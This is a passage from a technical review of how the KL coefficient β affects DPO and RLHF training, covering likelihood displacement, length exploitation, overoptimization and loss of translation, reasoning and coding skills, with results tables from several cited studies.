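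A small β forces the probability of at least the rejected answers to fall a long way. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the preferred answer's probability can't exceed 1, so beyond some point the gap can widen only if the rejected answer becomes less likely. If the reference gives a preferred summary a log-probability of −60, that summary can gain at most 60 nats. A gap of 22 nats is therefore possible without changing the rejected summary's probability, but a gap of 220 requires its log-probability to fall by at least 160 nats. Because the two summaries describe the same post, often in similar words, lowering the rejected one that much can easily lower the preferred one too.

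Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal case in which a sensible policy and a useless one have the same loss. A prompt has three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory preferences, one for the first answer over the second and one for the reverse, and the third answer never appears. If the reference gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. The policy can give them 50% each, or it can give each the same tiny probability and the third answer the rest. The value of β makes no difference, because h is zero in both cases.

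PPO would score the two policies differently. If the reference gave the third answer a probability of one in a million, always writing it would incur a penalty of 13.8β, which would be worthwhile only if the reward model scored that answer higher by at least as much. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the ambiguity in DPO is general, because there are vastly more possible answers than comparisons. Many different policies can therefore fit the same data equally well, and some of them put a lot of probability on answers that nobody compared.

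*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise account. It proves that one can derive the DPO loss from two objectives, so minimizing the loss is consistent with either. One is the usual RLHF objective. The other has a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize moving probability to any other answer.

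Under the second objective, every answer in the dataset ends with at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet, since most prompts come with only two answers. The 37% is an upper limit that holds for any β, and β determines how far below it an answer falls. If the best outside answer has a reward higher by g, the formula for the optimum works out to

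π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(−1 − g/β)

For g = 0.5, an answer from the dataset keeps 0.25% of its reference probability at β = 0.1 and less than one part in 10²² at β = 0.01. The result shows that the loss permits this solution, but not how often training reaches it instead of the ordinary one.

Preferred answers can lose probability while the policy improves. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this quantity and found that win rates first rose as the preferred answers lost probability, then declined past a certain point.

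### Optimism about unseen tokens

Rafailov and colleagues also offer a reason why a small β in particular should send probability to the wrong places. One can read a language model trained with DPO as a set of estimates of how much reward each possible next token will lead to. The estimated value V of a partly written answer then depends on the values of all the tokens that could follow:

V = β · log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(value of token / β)

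With a large β, the estimate V is close to the average value of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the reference. As β approaches zero, V approaches the highest value of any token. Suppose one token has a reference probability of 99% and a value of 0, and the other has a probability of 1% and appears in no training example, but training has mistakenly given it a value of 1. V is then 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1, and 0.95 at β = 0.01. With a small β, one overrated token is enough to give the text before it a high estimated value.

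This is the mechanism by which a small β favors rare exploits in PPO, applied one token at a time. It is still mostly theoretical as an explanation of DPO, and the paper's own toy experiment gives it little support. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. It first learned to imitate three of them and then trained on a single preference between two. DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and the trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs with identical settings also gave quite different results. With so little data, the ambiguity of the loss seems to matter more than β.

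### Win rates as the KL budget grows

In the main experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared their summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, lowering β from a high value increased the final KL and raised the win rate up to a point, after which the win rate fell. DPO and SLiC showed the same pattern with Gemma 2 (2B) on Anthropic's dialogue data.

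With a low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL kept rising. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. In these runs, training for a full epoch, which is not excessive, produced a worse model than stopping soon after warmup ended.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these results when win rates replace gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL fit about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

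At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and, with IPO, hardly overoptimized at all. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, policy size had little effect on overoptimization, but a larger reward model helped. The two findings are consistent because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so enlarging it improves the implicit reward. A β that is too low for a small model may therefore suit a larger one.

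With DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly were both almost unrelated to the win rate. A model can therefore keep fitting its training data while its summaries get worse.

### Length

Park and colleagues used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues, with β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Preferred answers in the data were on average only 3 or 4 tokens longer than rejected ones. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and their answers were longer when β was smaller.

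On the dialogues at β = 0.1, the answers nearly doubled in length within a tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at the same time. Over the rest of the two epochs, only the length and the KL kept increasing. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor long answers, so even the early improvement in win rate may have come partly from length.

DPO has no reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward had the same flaw as an explicit one, a preference for length that appeared only on unfamiliar text. Length explained between 30% and 46% of the implicit reward's variance on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with it on answers from the dataset.

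Yang and colleagues suggest a more mechanical cause. Every rejected answer ends with an end-of-text token. Pushing the answer's probability toward zero also lowers that token's probability, so the policy learns to keep writing. Training on preferred answers, which end with the same token, raises its probability, but this may not offset the decrease when the probabilities of rejected answers fall much further.

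Rafailov and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They measured how well length alone predicted the log-ratios of a policy's answers and found the strongest relationship in small models and in runs with a tight KL budget, which corresponds to a large β. When β is large, the policy changes little, and length accounts for much of that change. A small β lets the policy change in many other ways, so length explains a smaller share even though the answers are longer. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget learns the simplest features first. If so, raising β shortens answers without making the policy rely on better features to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

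Park and colleagues had more success with a direct correction. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation, which adds α · (length of y_w − length of y_l) to βh inside the sigmoid. This gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer and more weight to those in which it is shorter. On the dialogues at β = 0.1, this model improved steadily for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL, and answers little more than half as long.

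The length penalty also made low values of β more useful. Length-penalized models with a low β wrote answers as short as those of an ordinary model at β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20 percentage points higher on the dialogues and nearly 15 points higher on TL;DR. Their KL was also higher, so distance from the reference does not by itself explain why low-β models had done worse without the penalty. But the penalty removes only the length exploit. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on TL;DR over a wider range of KL, win rates still rose and then fell as KL increased, possibly more steeply than without the penalty.

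### Why KL is a weak restraint where data are scarce

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) traces the problem to the logarithm in the KL divergence, which makes the penalty grow only slowly as answers become too rare for their rewards to be estimated reliably. If an answer has probability p under the reference, a dataset of n samples from the reference contains it about np times, and the squared error in its estimated reward is roughly proportional to 1/(np). When p drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the squared error grows roughly a thousandfold, but the KL of a policy that always gives the answer is ln(1/p), which only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

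One of their examples makes the consequence concrete. Take a dataset of 1,000 pairs and a reference that gives a safe answer half the time. The safe answer is worth 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.05% each. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and everything else is worth 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward can only guess which one is good. If it guesses wrong, DPO ends with these policies:

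| | Safe answer | Worthless rare answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO at β = 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| DPO at β = 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.43 |
| DPO at β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |

At β = 0.05, the probability of the safe answer, the only good one with any support in the data, drops from 50% to 4%. This is likelihood displacement again, now caused by confident extrapolation to answers the data don't cover. The switch between the two answers comes at β = 1/(2 ln n) for n pairs, so going from 1,000 pairs to a million only halves the lowest safe β, from 0.072 to 0.036.

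A larger β solves the problem in this example, but Huang and colleagues also construct another where no β works well for DPO. In that example, any β high enough to prevent the error keeps the policy too close to a mediocre reference.

A remedy called χPO replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's. This adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows in proportion to z instead of log z. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can then make an answer at most about 1 + 1/β times as likely as the reference does, compared with exp(1/β) times for DPO. At β = 0.05, the limit is 21 times for χPO and 485 million times for DPO. In the example, χPO at β = 0.05 gives the worthless answer a probability of about 0.5%.

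Huang and colleagues then compared the two methods on TL;DR, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three runs per setting, and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against a fixed baseline:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

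This is the most direct evidence that too small a β can ruin a DPO run. With everything else equal, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.005 lowered the win rate after one epoch from 56% to 15%, and with further training the model lost almost every comparison. Even at β = 0.05, a common setting, the gain from the first epoch was gone after four. χPO was far more stable, although it too did worse after one epoch at 0.005 than at 0.05.

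A β of 0.005 is not a general threshold for danger, because this experiment used the model size that Rafailov and colleagues found most fragile. Its answers were also short summaries, for which a given gap h means a large change per token.

### Results in favor of a small β

Ivison and colleagues trained a much larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, to be a general assistant. In their pilot runs, β = 0.01 worked better than 0.1 or 0.001, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ worked best, with three epochs of training. DPO with these settings on their best dataset raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 56.8 to 61.0. Truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, while factual knowledge stayed the same.

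A β of 0.01 for three epochs is not far from the settings that wrecked the summarization model, and the learning rate was the same one that Rafailov and colleagues used. Model size probably explains part of the difference, and answer length may explain another part, since log-ratios add up over tokens. At β = 0.01, a 90% preference requires a gap of 220 nats, which is 3 nats per token for a pair of short summaries but less than 0.4 for two chat answers of 300 tokens. A model can therefore express that preference between long answers without changing the probability of any single token much. This would also fit the original DPO paper's choice of β = 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 for other tasks. However, none of these experiments varied answer length on its own, so length is only a plausible explanation.

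Yang and colleagues also got better results from the lower of two β values. They trained Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) with DPO at β = 0.1 and 0.3 and tested both on three instruction-following benchmarks. The models trained at 0.1 scored higher in all six comparisons, for example 10.8% against 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama. Their answers were 9% to 14% longer, but the scores were adjusted for length. Both values are well above the range where DPO collapsed in the other experiments, so the result mainly suggests that β can be too high.

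In the same work, Yang and colleagues tried to restrain the policy without using β. They measured how much DPO disturbed the angles between the weight vectors of neurons, and found that a lower β generally disturbed them more. They then restricted training to rotating the weights and changing their length, which keeps those angles fixed. This method trained very few parameters, scored higher than ordinary DPO on all three benchmarks with both models, and produced shorter answers. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from preserving the angles and how much from training fewer parameters. Two of their comparison methods, which also trained few parameters but did not preserve the angles, shortened the answers by a similar amount but scored lower.

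### Letting β vary

A single β applies equally to clear and doubtful preferences, so several methods adjust it during training. Wu and colleagues proposed β-DPO in 2024, which sets β for each batch of pairs. According to Lee and colleagues, it raises β when the implicit reward already separates the two answers widely, on the view that the policy has little left to learn from such pairs and should be updated cautiously on them.

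Lee and colleagues propose ε-DPO, which sets β separately for each pair. To estimate the policy under a slightly lower or higher β, the method moves the policy's token scores a little further from the reference's or a little closer to them, which requires no additional runs of either model. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows as β falls, the method uses a lower β for that pair. If the lead grows as β rises, it uses a higher one. Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

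In practice this does roughly the reverse of β-DPO, which raises β as a restraint. Here, the pairs that get a higher β tend to be those in which the preferred response has only a small lead in implicit reward. Because β also multiplies the gradient, raising it strengthens the training signal from those pairs.

| Llama 3 (8B) | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 22.3% |
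| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | – |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

Both methods beat a fixed β, although they adjust it in opposite directions. The scores for DPO and β-DPO come from other publications, so differences in setup could explain some of the gap. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, ε-DPO and DPO scored the same. In a cleaner comparison, which used Gemma 2 (2B) on Anthropic's dialogues with β ranging from 0.5 to 0.01, ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also did better at a given KL than TR-DPO, which loosens the restraint by periodically moving the reference toward the current policy.

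Pipano and colleagues arrived at a variable β from their analysis of displacement. The 37% in their result comes from the KL penalty, which for a single answer is lowest when the policy gives it 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. They prove that any penalty that is lowest at a ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) below 1 permits displacement in the same way, and they choose one that is lowest at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, looks like DPO with a separate coefficient for each answer, equal to β divided by that ratio. If a preferred answer falls to half its reference probability, its coefficient doubles.

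Llama 3 (8B) was trained on TL;DR for four epochs at β = 0.01, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the model before training.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO again deteriorated after the first epoch, this time with a larger and newer model than Pythia. Displacement also persisted. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

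SquaredPO reduced displacement but did not eliminate it, and Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary to prevent it, not sufficient. SquaredPO also brought no clear gain in quality. None of the three methods did much better than the untrained model at any point, and after one epoch DPO matched or slightly beat SquaredPO on general benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues used a standard β for DPO and did not tune it for their own loss, so SquaredPO might do better at another value. On this evidence, SquaredPO's advantage is that training for too long does little harm.

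## Loss of translation, reasoning and coding skills

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the preferences. After RLHF, a model may be more helpful in conversation but worse at translating French or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It can occur even if the reward model scores chat answers perfectly, because the policy gets no reward for keeping skills that the chat prompts don't test.

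A small β should make the policy lose more of its translation, reasoning and coding skills, since it lets the policy move further from the reference model, which still has them. However, raising β is an inefficient way to protect these skills.

### Why staying close on chat prompts is not enough

PPO measures KL only on the training prompts. How far the policy drifts on other prompts depends on the parameters that all prompts share. As a simplified example, suppose training can change a model in two ways. One change, of size u, affects both English chat and French translation, for instance by making the model paraphrase more freely. The other, of size v, affects only chat. On chat prompts, each unit of either change adds one point of reward. KL is roughly quadratic for small changes, so let it be (u² + v²)/2 on chat prompts and 8u² on translation prompts.

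If every training prompt is English chat, the policy maximizes

u + v − β · (u² + v²)/2

and the best choice is u = v = 1/β. The last two rows of the table add translation prompts to the training set. Neither change earns any reward on those prompts, but the KL penalty now covers them too.

| Training setup | Reward gain on chat | KL on chat (nats) | KL on translation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, chat only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 32 |
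| β = 1, chat only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| β = 2, chat only | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| β = 1, 4% translation prompts | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| β = 1, 50% translation prompts | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the KL on translation from 8 to 32 nats, but the training log, which covers only chat, shows just 4 nats. Raising β to 2 reduces the drift but halves the improvement on chat, because the penalty discourages v as much as u. If half of the prompts are translation, chat improves about as much as with β = 2, with roughly a seventieth of the drift on translation. The policy then learns almost entirely through v, which doesn't affect translation.

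KL on translation prompts measures only how much the policy has changed on them, and a policy could change a lot and translate better than before. The example therefore shows where β offers little protection, but not how much skill a model will lose.

### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

The best-known alignment tax is InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, and F1 scores an answer by the words it shares with the correct answer. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and many of DROP's require counting or arithmetic.

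| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, no examples (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuADv2, no examples (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
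| DROP, with examples (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The PPO model scored about 15 BLEU points below GPT-3 on translation without examples in the prompt, and about 18 F1 points below it on SQuADv2 with examples. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered most of these scores, so PPO isn't responsible for the whole difference. PPO's exact share is uncertain because it started from a different version of the fine-tuned model than the one in the table. The starting version had trained on the demonstrations for two epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

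Other abilities improved. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% for the PPO model. Making the model larger did not prevent the loss in translation skill. Without examples in the prompt, the PPO models scored below GPT-3 by 10.8 BLEU points at 1.3 billion parameters, 9.8 at 6 billion and 14.8 at 175 billion.

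The default β of 0.02 was within the range that human raters liked best, so these losses are not evidence that β was too low. A β that raters like can still come with large losses of skill.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a higher β would remove the losses. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without pretraining data, at values of β up to 2.0, which is 100 times the default. They measured KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model, though this choice made little difference. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, even though the reward fell sharply.

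Reward falls, as in the two-domain example, because a penalty on chat prompts discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Another probable cause of the incomplete recovery is that PPO starts from a fine-tuned model that may already have lost some skill, and pulling the model's chat answers toward GPT-3 does little to restore its reading comprehension.

Mixing in pretraining data worked better. It adds a term to the objective:

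γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the strength of the term. Up to a constant, this average is the negative KL divergence of the pretraining distribution from the policy, so the term acts as a second penalty, on text far more varied than the training prompts.

For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the drops in performance on DROP and SQuADv2. A single value of 27.8 worked well at every model size. The reward fell somewhat, but human ratings hardly depended on γ. The main drawback was that the amount of pretraining data Ouyang and colleagues chose doubled the training time. With half as much data, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run.

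Mixing in pretraining data did not fully reverse the losses at 175 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no examples, the model still scored 4.6 BLEU points below GPT-3 on translation and barely improved on DROP. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the 1.3-billion-parameter run, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 also fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it, despite the pretraining data.

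### What happens to skills when β changes

The InstructGPT sweep tested whether a very high β could remove the tax. Ivison and colleagues provide more direct evidence about low β. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with PPO at several values of β and compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters.

As β fell, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and was highest at the lowest β tested. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, dropped significantly. A developer who checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have concluded that β should be as low as possible. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the AlpacaEval 2 score rose because GPT-4 judges that benchmark and also provided the preferences used to train the reward models.

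Despite the drop in GSM8K accuracy, the policy may be no worse than the model it started from. At the usual settings, PPO had raised accuracy from 46% to 53% with the smaller reward model and to 58% with the larger one. A lower β would have to erase that gain before accuracy fell below the original 46%.

As β decreased, the average score over all 11 benchmarks fell steeply with the smaller reward model but less with the larger one. If the policy's distance from the reference model were the only cause of the losses, the reward model's size should matter much less. Some of what looks like forgetting at a low β is therefore probably overoptimization, in which the policy learns a worse way of answering mathematics questions because the reward model scores it too highly.

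In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tradeoff between reward and forgetting in OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned the model on conversations and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In their main method, they repeatedly sampled 32 answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-reward answer. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension declined throughout, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

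They also trained the model with PPO at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger β reduced forgetting only partly. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF kept more of the old skills at a given reward:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after

The averaging takes place after training, so a developer can try many values of α without another run, whereas each new β requires one.

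Lin and colleagues could not measure forgetting at β below 0.05 because training failed there. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller β led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, a pattern that held across more than 20 runs. It suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, and the reward dropped. This differs from the usual account of a β that is too low, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Ivison and colleagues used values in the same range without reporting such a collapse, so the 0.05 limit is probably specific to Lin and colleagues' setup.

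Lin and colleagues found pretraining data less useful than Ouyang and colleagues had. Even when they used four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, mixing it in beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on translation and common-sense questions. They attribute this to the size of the pretraining corpus. Their sample covered well under 1% of it, so some skills may hardly have appeared.

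Weight averaging is not a dependable remedy either. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that model merging, the general term for combining the weights of several models, did not reliably reduce forgetting in more recent training pipelines.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL on the training prompts predicts forgetting fairly well, even though it isn't measured on other domains. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. For each task, they used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and trained dozens of models with different settings. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

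With GRPO, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills, especially when the new task was mathematics. The GRPO runs rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty, so omitting the penalty didn't by itself cause much forgetting.

The difference in forgetting depended on how far training had moved the models from their starting point, measured by the KL on the new task. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues got a clearer result from a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence. When shown a handwritten digit, the classifier could answer with any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. Here the KL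 explained 96% of the variation, and reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning followed the same curve.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test whether reinforcement learning (RL) itself protects against forgetting. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the correct labels that would change the original model least, and it forgot even less than the RL-trained model. When they fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, it forgot roughly as much as the RL-trained model had. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend more on the distribution it ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

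These findings are compatible with the two-domain example. In the rows with only chat prompts, the KL on translation is always eight times the KL on chat, so each predicts the other perfectly. The ratio changes only when the training set includes translation prompts, and it drops to about 0.06 when they make up 50% of the set. KL on the training prompts can therefore predict forgetting well as long as the prompts stay the same, but poorly across different data mixtures.

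Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL in the opposite direction to the one that β penalizes. Their KL averages over the original model's answers, so it is more sensitive to answers that the policy has dropped. If a policy makes half of the original model's answers (by probability) a thousand times rarer and raises the rest in proportion, the penalized KL is 0.69 nats, but theirs is 3.1.

### Why DPO may forget more than PPO

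Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the source of its training answers. An on-policy method such as PPO or GRPO trains on the policy's own samples, so it can only reinforce answers that already have a reasonable probability. An offline method trains on a fixed set of answers, which may be very different from what the model would write. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, but this seems to matter less. An on-policy method that doesn't penalize wrong answers also reached high accuracy with a small KL.

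DPO is offline, so the same reasoning suggests it would forget more than PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with both methods on the same preference data. The model's coding score before preference training was 45.1.

| Preference data | Coding score after DPO | Coding score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 | 45.9 |
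| Nectar | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO never reduced the coding score, while DPO reduced it on three of the five datasets. The comparison supports the on-policy explanation but doesn't rule out others, because DPO trained for three epochs and PPO for one, and their values of β aren't directly comparable. DPO is also prone to likelihood displacement, which could make even the code in preferred answers less probable.

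The choice of data affected DPO results at least as much as the choice of algorithm. With the same DPO settings, coding scores across 14 datasets ranged from 37.7 for a newer set of Chatbot Arena comparisons to 46.6 for a set of mathematics solutions. Factual knowledge scores differed by at most about a point, so the damage was limited to certain skills.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the kinds of preference pair that cause forgetting in DPO. Among other features, they examined the difference between the reference model's average per-token log-probabilities for the two answers. The model has little to learn from a pair if the reference already strongly favors the preferred answer, but it must change a lot to learn a pair where the reference strongly favors the rejected one.

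When the pairs were grouped by the size of this gap, the average loss on general benchmarks rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth, although preference accuracy improved by the same 3.33 points in both. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also tended to cause more forgetting.

A small β could make redundant pairs more harmful, because pairs the policy has already learned keep influencing training for longer. Removing the redundant pairs might preserve skills with fewer drawbacks than raising β for the whole dataset.

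### Forgetting on the trained task itself

A policy can also lose skills that its training prompts do test. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding, with programs checking the answers. Their standard runs had no KL penalty.

For each test problem, they recorded the policy's success rate throughout training. The forgetting on a problem is the highest success rate so far minus the current one. The average improvement then splits into two parts:

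net improvement = average rise from the starting rate to the best rate − average forgetting

On mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base gained an average of 28.2 percentage points and lost 17.5 to forgetting, so its overall accuracy rose by 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%. The overall accuracy alone does not show that forgetting offset more than half of the gains.

GRPO can make such losses permanent, because a group of answers provides no training signal when all of them are wrong. With eight answers per problem, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time has a 43% chance of producing an all-wrong group. If its success rate falls to 1%, the chance rises to 92%, and few groups contain the correct answers it needs to recover.

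To test whether the order of the training data matters in itself, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. One model saw the answers in their original order and another saw them shuffled. On coding with Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Both models trained on the same answers, so the difference came from the way GRPO's training data shift as the policy changes.

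Shen and colleagues then added KL penalties with β = 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both values limited learning, and the policy still forgot more than it did with a replay method that kept training on earlier successful answers. On coding, the policy trained with the larger β could still solve most of the problems that the original model could solve within 64 attempts, but it learned much less. They point out that a fixed reference can only preserve what the original model could already do. If the policy learns to solve a problem at step 200 and forgets it at step 400, returning to the reference won't restore the solution.

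Replay preserved both kinds of skill better. On coding with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, these were the success rates with one attempt and with 64:

| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2% | 84.8% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 63.0% | 70.3% |
| GRPO with replay | 65.2% | 83.7% |

On mathematics, GRPO collapsed at the two highest learning rates that Shen and colleagues tried, and adding a KL penalty did not consistently prevent the collapse. Training with replay remained stable. These experiments show that β affects how much a policy forgets of the task it is trained on, but they don't measure whether training on mathematics damages other skills, such as translation.

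### The evidence on other languages

A direct test of how β affects multilingual skill would involve training otherwise identical models at several values of β, then measuring their performance in languages left out of training. Such tests are hard to find. Several recent experiments vary β in multilingual training, but they measure the skill being trained.

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter translation model with GRPO at four values of β and scored it with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a human translation.

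| Target language | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 51.14 | 51.03 | 51.23 | 51.14 |
| Traditional Chinese | 19.20 | 18.59 | 18.97 | 18.77 |

The value of β made almost no difference. The paper attributes this to LoRA, which already limited how far the model could drift by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices. The result might not hold for training that updates every weight.

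*OneQuery* (2026) trained a model to interpret shopping queries in many languages. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 slightly reduced its translation score (by 0.63 points) and its accuracy at recognizing languages (by 0.13). The model was trained on both tasks, so the higher β probably just slowed learning. *ExpLang* (2026) trained models to reason in several languages and found that turning GRPO's KL term on or off had little effect on accuracy or on whether the model used the requested language.

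Research on multilingual preference training suggests that the alignment tax is avoidable, but it does not isolate the effect of β. *CroCo* (2026) trained models on preference pairs in seven languages. With the 3-billion-parameter Aya model, DPO maintained or improved benchmark scores in 12 of 14 settings. Supervised fine-tuning on translated data lowered scores for almost every language, by as much as 11.3 points for Italian. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024) also found no alignment tax after preference training Llama 3 in five languages, even when it tested the model in Chinese, which was not one of the five.

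The PPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues come closest to directly testing how a low KL penalty affects coding and reasoning. A comparable test for DPO is hard to find. Lin and colleagues tried DPO at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 but did not publish benchmark scores for each value. The clearest results on β in DPO concern the quality of summaries and dialogue, the tasks the models were trained on. Those experiments did not measure coding ability, though it would be reasonable to expect a DPO model that has collapsed on summaries to have become worse at code too.

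### Lost skills and changed defaults

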